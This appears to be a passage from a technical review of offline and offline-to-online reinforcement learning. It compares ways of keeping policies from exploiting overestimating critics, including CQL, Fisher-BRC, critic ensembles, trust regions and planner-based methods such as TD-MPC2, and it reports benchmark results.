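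CQL did best on mixed datasets. On a mixture of random and expert data, it scored 110.5 for the hopper and 91.1 for the walker, while the best policy-constraint method scored 11.1 and 2.7. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods.

### Penalising the slope

The actor uses only the critic's gradient, so one can also penalise that gradient directly. In the one-state example, adding c × slope² to half the squared error changes the slope to 0.8/(1 + 300c), which is 0.4 at c = 0.0033 and 0.08 at c = 0.03. The slope stays positive for every c, so the penalty slows the ascent but never reverses it, and an unrestrained actor would still reach the limit of 1. If the actor also has a proximal penalty, halving the slope halves the step. The gradient penalty also flattens slopes that are correct. A penalty applied only to slopes above a theoretical maximum,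 such as the bound that Gao and colleagues proved in 2022, would not affect moderate slopes.

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, penalise only part of the slope. Their method, Fisher-BRC, first fits a density μ(a|s) to the recorded actions, then writes the critic as

Q(s, a) = log μ(a|s) + O(s, a)

where O is a neural network called the offset. The critic's loss is

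TD loss + c × average of ‖∇a O(s, a)‖² at the policy's actions

The actor's gradient is now ∇a log μ + ∇a O. If μ is Gaussian with mean b and variance σ², the first term is −(a − b)/σ², which pulls actions towards the data more strongly the farther away they are. At recorded actions, the TD loss still fits log μ + O to the usual targets, so the offset O can cancel the density term there. Away from the data, the penalty keeps the offset flat, so the gradient comes mainly from log μ. A proximal penalty on the actor, by contrast, pulls against the critic even where the critic is right.

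Kostrikov and colleagues show that this penalty corresponds to the Fisher divergence between the behaviour policy and a policy proportional to exp(Q), and that CQL's penalty is the KL divergence between the same two policies, in the same direction as in ordinary cloning. The Fisher divergence compares the gradients of the two policies' log densities.

The researchers illustrated Fisher-BRC on a task with one state, where the reward was |a| − 0.125 and the recorded actions lay between −0.25 and 0.25, so the best recorded actions were at the two ends of that range. With a KL penalty on the policy, the objective peaked near 0 when the penalty was strong and far outside the data when it was weak. Fisher-BRC's critic peaked near ±0.25 and depended less on the penalty's strength. The example suits the method because the researchers chose a density whose shape matched the reward's.

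On D4RL, training collapsed on most tasks without the penalty (c = 0), so the density term alone was too weak. With c = 1, results improved on expert data but fell on medium data, as happens with a proximal penalty that is too strong. With c = 0.1, Fisher-BRC scored 99.4 on medium data for the hopper, while two implementations of CQL scored 42.2 and 30.5. It also trained in 7.6 hours, including the cloning, compared with 16.3 for CQL, which has to sample many actions to estimate its smooth maximum.

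### Critics that disagree away from the data

Another approach penalises actions whose value estimates differ between critics. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained N critics and used the lowest estimate in both the training target and the actor's objective. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Training gives the critics similar estimates at recorded actions, so using the lowest mainly reduces the values of unrecorded ones.

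Taking the lowest of several critics' values can correct a slope that the data don't determine. In the two-coordinate example, the critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v agree on all the data, which lie at v = 0. The lower of the two is u − 0.75|v|, which decreases as v moves away from 0 in either direction, so gradient ascent stays near v = 0. But if both critics were u + 0.75v, the lower one would have the same misleading slope. An and colleagues found that the critics' gradients tended to align, and that performance fell when they did. The method needed 500 critics on the medium hopper data.

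Their improved version, EDAC, trains the critics to have different slopes. It adds to the TD loss

c/(N − 1) × sum over pairs of critics of the cosine similarity between ∇a Qᵢ and ∇a Qⱼ

which it evaluates at recorded actions. When the slopes there point in different directions, the estimates spread apart as soon as the action leaves the data. The term also pushes slopes apart in directions where the data do determine them, and there the TD loss has to resist it.

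Across 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2 and the plain ensemble 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for the plain ensemble with only two critics. On the hopper tasks, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics, while the plain ensemble needed 200 to 500. EDAC's lead was larger on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where it scored 52.1 and the plain ensemble 9.5. Both methods and CQL scored close to zero on most of the other hand tasks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the large number of critics as the plain ensemble's drawback.

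CQL's scores vary a lot between implementations. On mixed medium and expert data for the cheetah, it scored 95.0 when An and colleagues ran it, 21.7 and 58.6 in two versions that Kostrikov and colleagues ran, and 62.4 in the original CQL paper. Differences between versions of the dataset may explain some of this.

Ensembles probably protect less well when actions have many dimensions. The gradients of N critics can differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent directions. For an action chunk of 35 numbers, ten critics therefore have the same slope in at least 26 independent directions, and taking the lowest estimate doesn't change the slope in those directions.

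### Bounding the values

Layer normalisation needs no extra loss. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, write the critic's last layer as a weight vector w applied to the signals from the layer below, after the ReLU function. Normalisation keeps the length of the signal vector at 1 or less, and the ReLU can only shorten it, so

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

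for every action, recorded or not. Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, the critic therefore has to flatten out eventually, because the normalised signals approach a fixed pattern along any direction.

In their setting, the agent learns online with recorded data mixed into each batch. When they kept only the 22 expert demonstrations out of 500 trajectories for the robot-hand tasks, the agent made no progress on any task without layer normalisation, but with it outperformed earlier methods that used all the data. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checked the effect offline by adding layer normalisation to TD3+BC on medium data for the hopper and the cheetah. Normalising the critic made training faster and steadier, although the test used only three seeds.

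The bound limits values and therefore the runaway growth that bootstrapping can cause, but it does little to constrain their slopes within the allowed range of actions. In the unrestrained actors described earlier, layer normalisation hardly changed how close the hopper's actions came to their limits. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* concludes that values outside the data have to fall, not just stay bounded. It combines layer normalisation with larger rewards and penalises the critic's values for infeasible actions, so that values decline gradually beyond the data.

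### Using the gradient at the policy's own action

Recent work on flow policies compares several of these remedies inside one algorithm. In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, Dong and colleagues simplify TRQAM, which needs a backward pass through the frozen flow at every step to carry the critic's gradient back from the finished action. Their method, SQAM, replaces the Jacobian at each step with a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives

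gradient carried back to time t ≈ t × ∇a Q(s, finished action)

once they drop a factor that affects only its length. Substituting this into TRQAM's training target gives a simple rule for the change in velocity:

v − v₀ = ((1 − t)/β) × ∇a Q(s, finished action)

The critic's gradient at the policy's own action pushes every flow step, most strongly at the start. If the pretrained flow carried each push through unchanged, the pushes would add up to a shift of ∇a Q/(2β), which has the same form as the step under a squared-distance penalty.

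The justification for the shortcut is that the Jacobian of the pretrained policy, averaged over a batch of states, is nearly diagonal in all ten OGBench environments. However, off-diagonal entries can be large in individual states and cancel in the average, which weakens this evidence. When Dong and colleagues compared the exact and simplified gradients directly, the two always pointed in broadly the same direction, but the angle between them was larger on manipulation tasks than on locomotion tasks. The exact update took about 50% longer than the simplified one at every policy size they tried.

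Liu and colleagues had argued that the Jacobian removes the parts of the critic's gradient that the data leave undetermined. SQAM gives up this filter, so it relies more heavily on the critic. In practice, the shortcut alone did badly on manipulation tasks. SQAM therefore adds a value penalty to the critic's loss:

c × ( Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, recorded action) )

This resembles CQL's penalty, but it uses the single action that the actor's update has already generated, so it needs no extra sampling.

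### Four ways to train the critic

Dong and colleagues compared this penalty with three alternatives, leaving the rest of SQAM unchanged. They ran each one with a range of strengths and eight seeds.

| Critic | Change to its training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value penalty | Adds the term above | Best with three and four cubes, little gain in most other environments |
| Gradient penalty | Adds c‖∇a Q‖² at the policy's action | Helped, most clearly with four cubes and the 9-button puzzle, but the largest c hurt several environments |
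| In-sample critic | Uses IQL's targets, from recorded actions only | No real gain with three and four cubes, and worse than no change in most environments |
| Distance penalty | Subtracts the squared distance between the policy's next action and the recorded one from the target | Close to no change, except at its largest strength |

Every version already had ten critics and layer normalisation, so the table shows what each scheme added to those two remedies.

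The results are consistent with how each scheme trains the critic. The in-sample critic never trains at the policy's action, so nothing corrects its slope there. The distance penalty lowers the target for actions far from the data but doesn't act on the critic's estimate at the policy's current action. In ReBRAC's own tests, the penalty in the target had also made hardly any difference.

The value penalty and the gradient penalty are related through a first-order approximation:

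Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, recorded action) ≈ ∇a Q · (policy's action − recorded action)

The value penalty mainly lowers the critic's slope along the line from the recorded action to the policy's action, whereas the gradient penalty shrinks the slope in every direction. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the critic u + 0.75v has led the policy from (0, 0) to (1, 0.75). The value penalty lowers the slope in v, and fitting the data doesn't counteract this because the data never vary in v. The slope in v can then become negative, which moves the policy back towards the data. A gradient penalty would only bring it to zero. This may explain why the value penalty did better, though this reasoning uses an approximation that is reliable only when the two actions are close together.

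Dong and colleagues also tried the value penalty with the exact gradient. It raised TRQAM's success by 18 and 23 percentage points on a three-cube task and a four-cube task, and SQAM's by 48.5 and 78. This supports their explanation that SQAM depends more on the critic's gradient. In the main results, TRQAM without the penalty reached 42% and 18% on these tasks, and SQAM with it reached 75% and 87%. Subtracting the gains suggests that SQAM would do worse than TRQAM on both tasks if neither used the penalty.

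### Results on OGBench and on a robot

The table gives success rates in percent after offline training, averaged over five tasks per environment.

| Environment | TRQAM | SQAM |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 89 | 91 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 41 | 62 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 84 | 94 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 36 | 54 |
| Scene with several objects | 79 | 79 |
| Puzzle with 9 buttons | 100 | 100 |
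| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 99 | 85 |
| Two cubes | 81 | 58 |
| Three cubes | 50 | 72 |
| Four cubes | 19 | 54 |
| All 50 tasks | 68 | 75 |

SQAM's gains came mostly from the four environments where earlier methods had done worst. It lost 14 points on the larger puzzle and 23 on the two-cube tasks. Dong and colleagues used a value penalty of 0.3 everywhere except the two-cube tasks, where it lowered success. They turned it off there, so SQAM ran with the simplified gradient and only the ensemble and layer normalisation to protect the critic. They don't explain why the penalty helps with three and four cubes but hurts with two.

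A better critic did not remove the need to constrain the policy. When Dong and colleagues repeated their sweep of the KL budget with SQAM, success stayed level or fell steadily in most environments as the budget grew, though success on the 16-button puzzle was again higher with a looser budget. They then removed the budget and fixed β at values from 0.1 to 10, keeping the value penalty. A β of 0.1 worked best in the giant maze but failed on the 9-button puzzle, where 10 worked best, and 10 failed in the large maze.

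They also tested SQAM on a two-armed robot with 20-joint hands. They started with a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and first fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations per task. Each action chunk covered 16 steps and 54 joints, or 864 numbers. The table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Method | Flip a plastic bag | Put a straw in a cup | Put fruit in a pot and close the lid |
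|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| SQAM, offline | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| SQAM, after online training | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| EXPO-FT, offline | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| EXPO-FT, after online training | 15 | 0 | 3 |

EXPO-FT freezes the pretrained policy and learns corrections to its actions. It ran without the human interventions it normally includes, so the comparison may understate its performance. SQAM's offline gain on any single task could be due to chance, but across all three tasks it succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, against 26 for fine-tuning alone, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. The value penalty's strength was only 0.01 in these trials, and the researchers did not test the robot without the penalty, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

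### Too much pessimism

A critic that underrates every action missing from its training data keeps the policy from exploiting the critic's errors, but also from finding improvements. Even the common practice of taking the lower of two critics' estimates can be too cautious. Ball and colleagues found that this reduced performance in a large maze and on a humanoid walking task, and that using one critic's estimate in the target restored performance in both.

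Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for a middle course between trusting the critic everywhere and using only recorded actions. Their training target is

r + γ × ( ρ × best Q near the recorded actions + (1 − ρ) × best Q among the recorded actions )

where ρ is between 0 and 1. In the one-state example, the best recorded action is worth 0.16. If the policy may go 0.1 beyond the data, it can reach the action 0.3, which the straight-line critic scores at 0.24 and whose true value is 0.21. With ρ = 0.5, the best value that enters the target is 0.20.

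Mao and colleagues support the use of nearby actions with a theorem about a single small training step. Under smoothness conditions, the step changes the critic at a nearby unrecorded action almost as if the data had contained that action, with an error that grows with distance. If the critic generalises perfectly in this region, their policy is at least as good as the best one that uses only recorded actions. If it generalises badly, the overestimate relative to training on recorded actions alone is at most

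ργεK/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the distance the policy may go beyond the data, and K is the critic's steepest slope, so a penalty that limits the slope would also tighten this bound. The bound can still be large. With ρ = 0.25, ε = 0.1, K = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, it is about 2, compared with 8 for ρ = 1. Mao and colleagues say that the mixture reduces the discount on generalisation errors from γ to ργ, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) remains because errors that have already reached the recorded actions keep spreading through the other part of the target.

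Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce CQL's pessimism by computing the critic's target from several recorded steps instead of one. This brings the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's true value, which keeps the learned policy near the data with less underestimation. They prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, and report consistently better D4RL scores than methods with one-step targets. The longer targets also include the effects of the behaviour policy's later mistakes, so they probably help least when the recorded behaviour is poor.

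## Is the penalty still needed once the agent can collect new data?

An online agent can try an action that the critic overrates and then train on the result. In the earlier one-state example, the critic's slope of 0.8 pushed the action to its limit of 1. Trying that action once earns 0 and is enough to remove the error, because the least-squares line through this result and the three old records has a slope of −0.06.

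Correcting the critic is harder in a real task. One network chooses the action in every state, so an update that pushes one movement too far also changes the others. If the agent is rewarded only for success, a policy that has lost its skill gets no reward, and a long run of failures gives the critic little evidence about which actions would work. The new data may therefore correct the critic too late to save the skill the policy gained in pretraining.

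### Collapse at the start of fine-tuning

Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023, *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*) pretrained policies with TD3+BC on eight D4RL datasets for four simulated walking robots. They then trained each policy online for 200,000 steps, either keeping the cloning penalty or dropping it, which leaves plain TD3. The policies improved slowly with the penalty and faster without it, but on several datasets dropping it made the score fall sharply as soon as online training began. Luo and colleagues call this policy collapse and attribute it to a critic that is too optimistic about states the agent meets for the first time. The collapse was worse after pretraining on medium data, which come from a single policy, than on the more varied replay data.

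The recorded data stayed in the replay buffer during these runs, so the penalty kept pulling the policy towards old actions. When the researchers left that data out, TD3+BC remained stable and matched or beat plain TD3 on six of the eight datasets. The penalty then pulled the policy towards actions the agent had taken online, which changed as the agent improved.

### Anchors and trust regions

An anchor's reference stays fixed, while a trust region's reference moves with the policy. In the one-state example, suppose the critic is exact and the penalty weight λ is 5. An anchor at 0.1 holds the action at 0.17 permanently. If the penalty is instead on the distance from the previous action, each update closes a sixth of the remaining gap to the optimum of 0.5, and the action reaches 0.44 after ten updates.

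With the straight-line critic, each such update moves the action by 0.08, and the action reaches its limit on the twelfth update. A trust region therefore only delays the drift in offline training. The delay is useful online because the agent can observe what the actions 0.18 and 0.26 are worth before it goes further.

Luo and colleagues built a trust region into TD3 and called the result TD3-C. The actor maximises the critic's score subject to

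average over states of ‖π(s) − π̄(s)‖² ≤ ε

where π̄ is a slowly updated copy of the policy and ε is 0.00001. The table gives average D4RL scores after online training, with the recordings in the buffer. The pretrained policies had started at about 74 on the medium data and 60 to 65 on the replay data.

| Pretraining data | TD3 | TD3-C | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 90.9 | 88.8 | 78.2 |
| Replay | 100.2 | 95.3 | 88.4 |

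TD3-C kept most of the speed of plain TD3 and was more stable, but it still collapsed on the medium data for the four-legged robot. If the buffer starts with a million recorded steps, the first 10,000 new ones make up only about 1% of each batch, so early training is almost offline and the critic's errors go uncorrected. TD3-C also caps the length of the critic's action gradient, which may explain part of its stability.

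Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PROTO*, put the moving reference into a KL penalty. At round k, the policy maximises

average of Q(s, a) − α log( π(a|s) / πₖ(a|s) ) under π

where πₖ is the policy from the previous round and π₀ is the pretrained one. The critic's targets include the same penalty, and α shrinks during training. The paper proves that a fixed constraint can leave a permanent loss of up to 1/(1 − γ) times the shortfall of the best policy the constraint allows. For the moving reference, the bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as 1/(k + 1) and another that depends on the average of the critic's errors over all rounds. Errors of mixed sign cancel in that average, but a persistent overestimate would not.

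Li and colleagues replaced πₖ with the fixed pretrained policy and kept everything else the same, including the schedule that relaxes the penalty. This gave worse results on the D4RL tasks, so relaxing the penalty over time did not fully make up for using the wrong reference policy.

The effect of keeping the penalty depends on how good the pretrained policy is. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares a KL penalty that fades during fine-tuning with a constant one and with none. The constant penalty lowered final performance mainly where pretraining had not produced a strong policy, as in a large maze and a kitchen task. The fading penalty prevented catastrophic failures most clearly when the pretrained policy was good.

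Some methods described as trust regions are really anchors. The trust region in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026), like the KL budget of Dong and colleagues, is centred on the pretrained flow during offline-to-online fine-tuning.

### A gradient step against a random step

TD3-C and PROTO used simple policies that output a single action or a Gaussian distribution over actions. Tang and colleagues asked whether a pretrained flow policy also works without an anchor. Their policy generates its action in one step, which rules out backpropagation through a long chain as the cause of any failure. They mainly tested it on tool-hang, a simulated task in which an arm inserts a hook into a base and then hangs a wrench on it. After cloning 200 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about half the time. The critic was an ensemble of ten layer-normalised networks, and half of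 every batch came from the demonstrations.

Without a cloning penalty towards the demonstrated actions, following the critic's gradient reduced success to zero for about half of the million training steps. With the penalty, success also fell to zero, but for only a fifth to a third of the run. The runs with the penalty recovered to between 50% and 60%, roughly where they had started, while those without it ended at 33% to 55% across four seeds. When both the penalty and the demonstrations in the batches were removed, success fell to zero and never recovered.

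To find out how far they could update the policy before its success rate fell, Tang and colleagues froze the critic from a run that had ended at 93% success. They computed the critic's gradient once for the pretrained policy, moved the policy different distances along it, and measured success without further training. A move of 0.01% of the length of the parameter vector halved the success rate, although the successful run had ended hundreds of times further from the pretrained policy. The policy could evidently move that far, but not in a straight line along one gradient.

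They measured each change by its effect on the actions:

d(θ, θ′) = √( average of ‖action from θ′ − action from θ‖² )

The average is over a fixed set of 32 demonstration states with eight noise vectors each. Small changes in any direction preserved success. With larger changes, a step along the critic's gradient lowered success more than a random step with the same d, even though the random step had to move the parameters about a hundred times as far. This result would be expected if the gradient leads towards actions the critic overrates. But a gradient step also changes the actions in a coordinated way, which could be harmful by itself, and the researchers say their experiments don't isolate the effect of critic errors.

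### Limiting the change in each episode

Their method, Simple Flow Gradient (SFG), keeps two copies of the actor. During an episode, one copy collects data and takes ordinary gradient steps, while the other stays fixed. When the episode ends, the fixed copy moves part of the way towards the trained one:

θ_new = θ + α(θ_trained − θ)

If d between the two copies is at most δ, α is 1. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the α that makes d equal to δ. Both copies then restart from θ_new. The method doesn't penalize moving away from the data or the pretrained policy, and the limit doesn't apply within an episode.

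With δ = 0.01, each of the 56 numbers in a tool-hang action chunk can change by only about 0.0013 per episode on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Over the first 300,000 steps, the median change proposed during training was 0.15 for the whole chunk, so the projection kept about a fifteenth of it.

The limit and the anchor restrict different things. The table compares them on tool-hang, at a higher learning rate and with δ = 0.05. It uses d to measure both the policy's distance from its starting point and the total length of its path.

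| Update | Distance from the start | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.3 | about 1,400 |
| Cloning anchor | about 1.1 | about 430 |
| Limit per episode | 2.3 | 80 |

The anchored policy stayed close to its starting point but kept moving back and forth. The limited policy ended twice as far from its starting point, though it took a much shorter path. The unrestricted policy was more than 7 away within the first few episodes and came back only slowly, which matches how it lost skill and then partly recovered it.

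### Results without an anchor

Tang and colleagues compared SFG with six other ways of fine-tuning a flow or diffusion policy, giving each method 1.4 million online steps and four seeds. Four of the seven tasks used a robot arm, and three took place in a simulated kitchen, where the score is the fraction of four subtasks completed. SFG's average final score was 0.98, against 0.93 for the best of the others. It reached 0.8 after an average of 210,000 steps, while the fastest of the others needed 560,000. When SFG started from a one-step copy of the ten-step flow policy used by that method, the gap narrowed, with final scores of 0.94 for SFG and 0.91 for the other method. Because the experiment compared complete methods, it doesn't show that the limit caused the whole difference.

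Changing one component at a time makes the effect of each easier to see. The table shows average scores over the first 300,000 steps and at the end of training. In kitchen-partial, many demonstrations stop early.

| Version | Tool-hang, early | Tool-hang, final | Kitchen-partial, early | Kitchen-partial, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFG (δ = 0.01) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
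| δ = 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| δ = 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| No limit, a tenth of the learning rate | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| No demonstrations in the batches | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The limit made almost no difference to the final scores. On tool-hang, it preserved the pretrained skill during the early steps, which matters a lot if a real robot has to work while it learns. The kitchen policy had little skill to lose, since it never completed all four subtasks before fine-tuning, and a looser limit sped up its progress. A lower learning rate only partly replaced the limit, because the size of the proposed changes varies with the task and the stage of training.

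The researchers also tried adding a strong cloning anchor to the limit, and the results were much worse. Final success on tool-hang fell from 90% with the limit alone to 24%, and the share of kitchen-partial attempts that completed all four subtasks fell from 99% to 13%. They had raised the anchor's weight from 1 to 150 to offset a learning rate 150 times lower. But their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels the overall scale of the loss, so the increase probably made cloning far outweigh the critic. The cloning term also pulls the actions from all noise vectors towards the same recorded action, which could explain why the policy ended up worse than it began. The result doesn't rule out a weaker anchor, or one towards the pretrained policy.

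A proximal penalty did nearly as well as the projection when the penalty's reference moved. Tang and colleagues penalised the squared distance from the actor as it stood at the start of each episode. Averaged over three tasks, the penalty's final score was 0.95, against 0.96 for the projection, and its early score was 0.68, against 0.71. The penalty was worse at preserving skill on tool-hang but faster on the other two tasks. The choice of reference therefore seems to matter more than whether the restriction is a penalty or a hard limit.

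### Cloning the agent's own successes

SFG did less well on a long task in which two arms transfer an object. Its one-step version, whose pretrained policy succeeded only 5% of the time, never succeeded after fine-tuning began. A version with a three-step flow policy improved from 54% to 81% success, while the best competing method, OGPO, reached 87%. Even with the limit, the three-step policy's success rate fell to about 10% in the first 200,000 steps and didn't return to 50% until about step 500,000. Without the limit, the success rate was zero from the first evaluation onwards.

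Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) avoid the critic's action gradient in *OGPO* because they consider it unreliable in tasks with a lot of contact. For each stored state, their method samples 32 actions from the current policy and scores them with the critic. It then raises the probability of actions that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. OGPO also has a trust region, which limits how far each update can move the policy's probabilities from those of a slowly updated copy.

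The basic version still exploited the critic's errors. With a reward of −1 for every step until the task was complete, the policy learned to finish faster while its success rate stalled or oscillated. An experiment with camera images suggests that the critic is the weak part. An image-based policy trained well when its critic received exact object positions, but training failed when the critic received images instead.

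Patil and colleagues make two changes. The first adds a cloning loss on the agent's own successful episodes, which raises the probability of actions that worked and makes it harder for the critic to move the policy away from them. The second uses the critics' estimates only when the whole ensemble agrees on whether an action is better or worse than the group's average, and then uses the estimate closest to zero. If three critics rate an action at +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, the update uses +0.1. If one of them rates it at −0.1 instead, the action has no effect on the update. The second change greatly reduced the drop at the start of fine-tuning and was necessary for stable training from images.

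Tang and colleagues count the cloning loss as an anchor, but it differs from the penalties that work offline because its reference is a growing collection of successes, at first mostly from the pretrained policy and later from the improved one. Patil and colleagues advise against penalising distance from the pretrained policy, which they say is not the best remedy for critic errors. The result on the two-armed task therefore supports imitating successful behaviour, but it is weak evidence for staying close to the pretrained policy. The six-point gap is also not decisive with four seeds per method.

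Both methods need successful experience. SFG gets it from demonstrations. Without them, its final score on tool-hang fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and it never completed all four kitchen-partial subtasks in one attempt. OGPO can bring weak cloned policies to nearly full success without expert data in its buffer, but it starts from a policy that sometimes succeeds, and it stores those successes.

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that when the demonstrations are no longer available, cloning everything the agent does quickly erases the pretrained behaviour and makes the actions less varied, so the critic gets less useful data. Freezing the pretrained behaviour model instead improved three methods on seven OGBench environments. By contrast, TD3+BC remained stable in tests by Luo and colleagues, where the recordings were also gone and the penalty pulled the policy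 towards the agent's own online actions. This may be because their walking tasks reward every step, so even a narrow policy keeps receiving feedback.

### Evidence from real robots

Methods tested on real robots tend to keep some tie to the pretrained model. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) freezes a large model that turns camera images and instructions into action chunks. A small actor receives the model's proposed chunk and a compressed summary of its internal state, and learns to raise the critic's score while staying close to the proposal. Each proposal already follows one way of doing the task, so the small actor doesn't have to average several. Within a few hours of practice, success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot became up to three times as fast at the hardest parts of four precise tasks. Training also included corrections by human operators,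 so these gains don't measure how much staying close to the proposal contributes.

Another approach keeps the critic's gradient away from the large pretrained model. *EXPO-FT* (2026) updates this model during real-world training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026), the model learns only by supervised updates, while a separate network edits the actions to maximise the critic's score.

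*FORCE* (2026) attributes the early loss of skill to an unstable critic. The method first trains the critic on attempts by the current policy, then uses it to filter the actions the policy learns from. Across simulated and real tasks, success rose by 79 percentage points without human intervention. Patil and colleagues also tried training the critic in advance, but found that doing so made little difference in their simulated tasks.

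SFG has run only in simulation. A real robot would be a harder test of its limit, because the copy of the actor that collects each episode can change by more than δ before the episode ends.

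## Why do planners that use a learned value function overestimate?

An agent that plans ahead can have a badly wrong critic even when it collects its own data. In one widely used family of methods, a planner chooses the actions the agent executes, while a separate policy network supplies the actions in the critic's training targets. The policy network follows the critic's gradient towards actions the planner rarely executes, so new data seldom correct the critic's scores for those actions.

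### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few steps ahead, executes only the first action, and plans again from the next state. Like the planners described earlier, temporal-difference MPC adds a learned value at the end of each plan. Its standard version, TD-MPC2, compresses each observation into a short vector and trains networks to predict the next vector, the reward, the value of an action, and a good action.

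The planner keeps a bell curve over sequences of three actions. In the standard settings, which *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses, it considers 512 sequences at a time, 24 of them from the policy network. It runs each sequence through the model, scores it, refits the curve to the 64 best and repeats this six times. The search doesn't use the critic's gradient, but the scores depend heavily on the critic. For example, if every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the three planned steps add 2.97 to a sequence's score and the value at the end adds 97.03.

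The next action in the critic's target comes from the policy network, as in ordinary actor-critic training. Using the planner's action instead would take a separate search for each of the 256 transitions in a batch, as Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The planner therefore acts as the behaviour policy, and the network's actions drift away from the stored actions, much as an offline actor's do.

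### Why new data do not correct the error

Suppose the policy network recommends the hard push from the earlier plug example, which the critic overrates at 0.9. When the planner simulates the push, the model predicts a jam, so the agent pushes gently instead. The buffer gains another gentle push but no data on the hard one that could correct the critic. In the next training step, the target for the preceding movement still contains the score of 0.9.

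Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of six states. When a planner that looks one step ahead starts from one side of the graph, it takes the best route and never visits an overrated end state. When it starts from the other side, the overestimate misleads it. An agent that followed the estimates would have visited that state early and corrected its value.

The planner avoids only the errors that show up within three steps. At the end of each imagined sequence, the critic scores another action from the policy network, so the search favours sequences that end where the critic overestimates value.

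### How large the overestimate is

Lin and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate at the start of an episode with the discounted return of the policy network over 100 episodes. They chose the start because that is where errors accumulate as bootstrapping carries them back from later states.

| Task | Numbers per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
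| Dog, trotting | 38 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The overestimate grows with the number of action dimensions, but that isn't the whole explanation, because the overestimates on the two humanoid tasks, which use the same robot, differ by a factor of three. The overestimate is also measured against the policy network's return, which is usually lower than the planner's.

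Chang and colleagues measured the error against the planner's own return. They started from MR.Q, a method that learns a world model only to get better features and does not plan. Adding TD-MPC2's planner lowered MR.Q's return on 16 of 17 tasks and caused overestimation on nearly all of them. The one task where the return did not fall, a four-legged robot, had the smallest overestimate. Planning improved TD-MPC2's return on 12 of the 17 tasks, although its predictions were about as accurate as MR.Q's, so model accuracy cannot explain the difference.

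### Does the mismatch feed on itself?

Lin and colleagues argue that it does. Let δₖ be the largest gap, over all states, between the planner's true value and the policy network's after training round k, and let εₖ be the critic's largest error. They prove that

δₖ ≤ ( (1 + γᴴ) δₖ₋₁ + 2γ(1 + γᴴ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) × εₖ₋₁ + model and search errors ) / (1 − γᴴ)

where H is the number of planned steps. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the previous gap counts 66 times and the previous critic error 13,200 times. No gap can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the limit soon exceeds anything possible. It leaves room for the gap to grow from round to round, but doesn't prove that it will.

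Under a companion theorem, a gap in returns implies a difference between the two policies, but with the same γ even the largest possible gap guarantees a difference of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence for accumulation therefore comes from experiments. When the planner looked only one step ahead on the running task, the value error grew almost linearly for two million steps. When it looked three steps ahead, the error grew faster at first and then its growth slowed.

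### A penalty towards the planner's actions

The remedy in TD-M(PC)² changes fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code. For each stored state, the buffer also keeps μ, the bell curve the planner settled on there. The policy network then maximises

average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s) under π

The α term keeps the policy slightly random. Like the KL penalty between bell curves, the β term penalises an action's squared distance from the centre of μ, with a strength of β/(2σ²), where σ is the width of μ. The planner's σ can range from 0.05 to 2, so with the standard β of 1, the strength ranges from 200 when the planner's best action sequences agree to 0.125 when they disagree. The penalty stays off until the critic's estimates have spread out enough, because applying it early sometimes kept the agent from finding any reward. On one humanoid task, it stayed off for about 100,000 steps.

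The reference here follows the planner with a delay, rather than being the anchor used in offline learning or the policy's own previous version. The planner can improve on whatever the network outputs.

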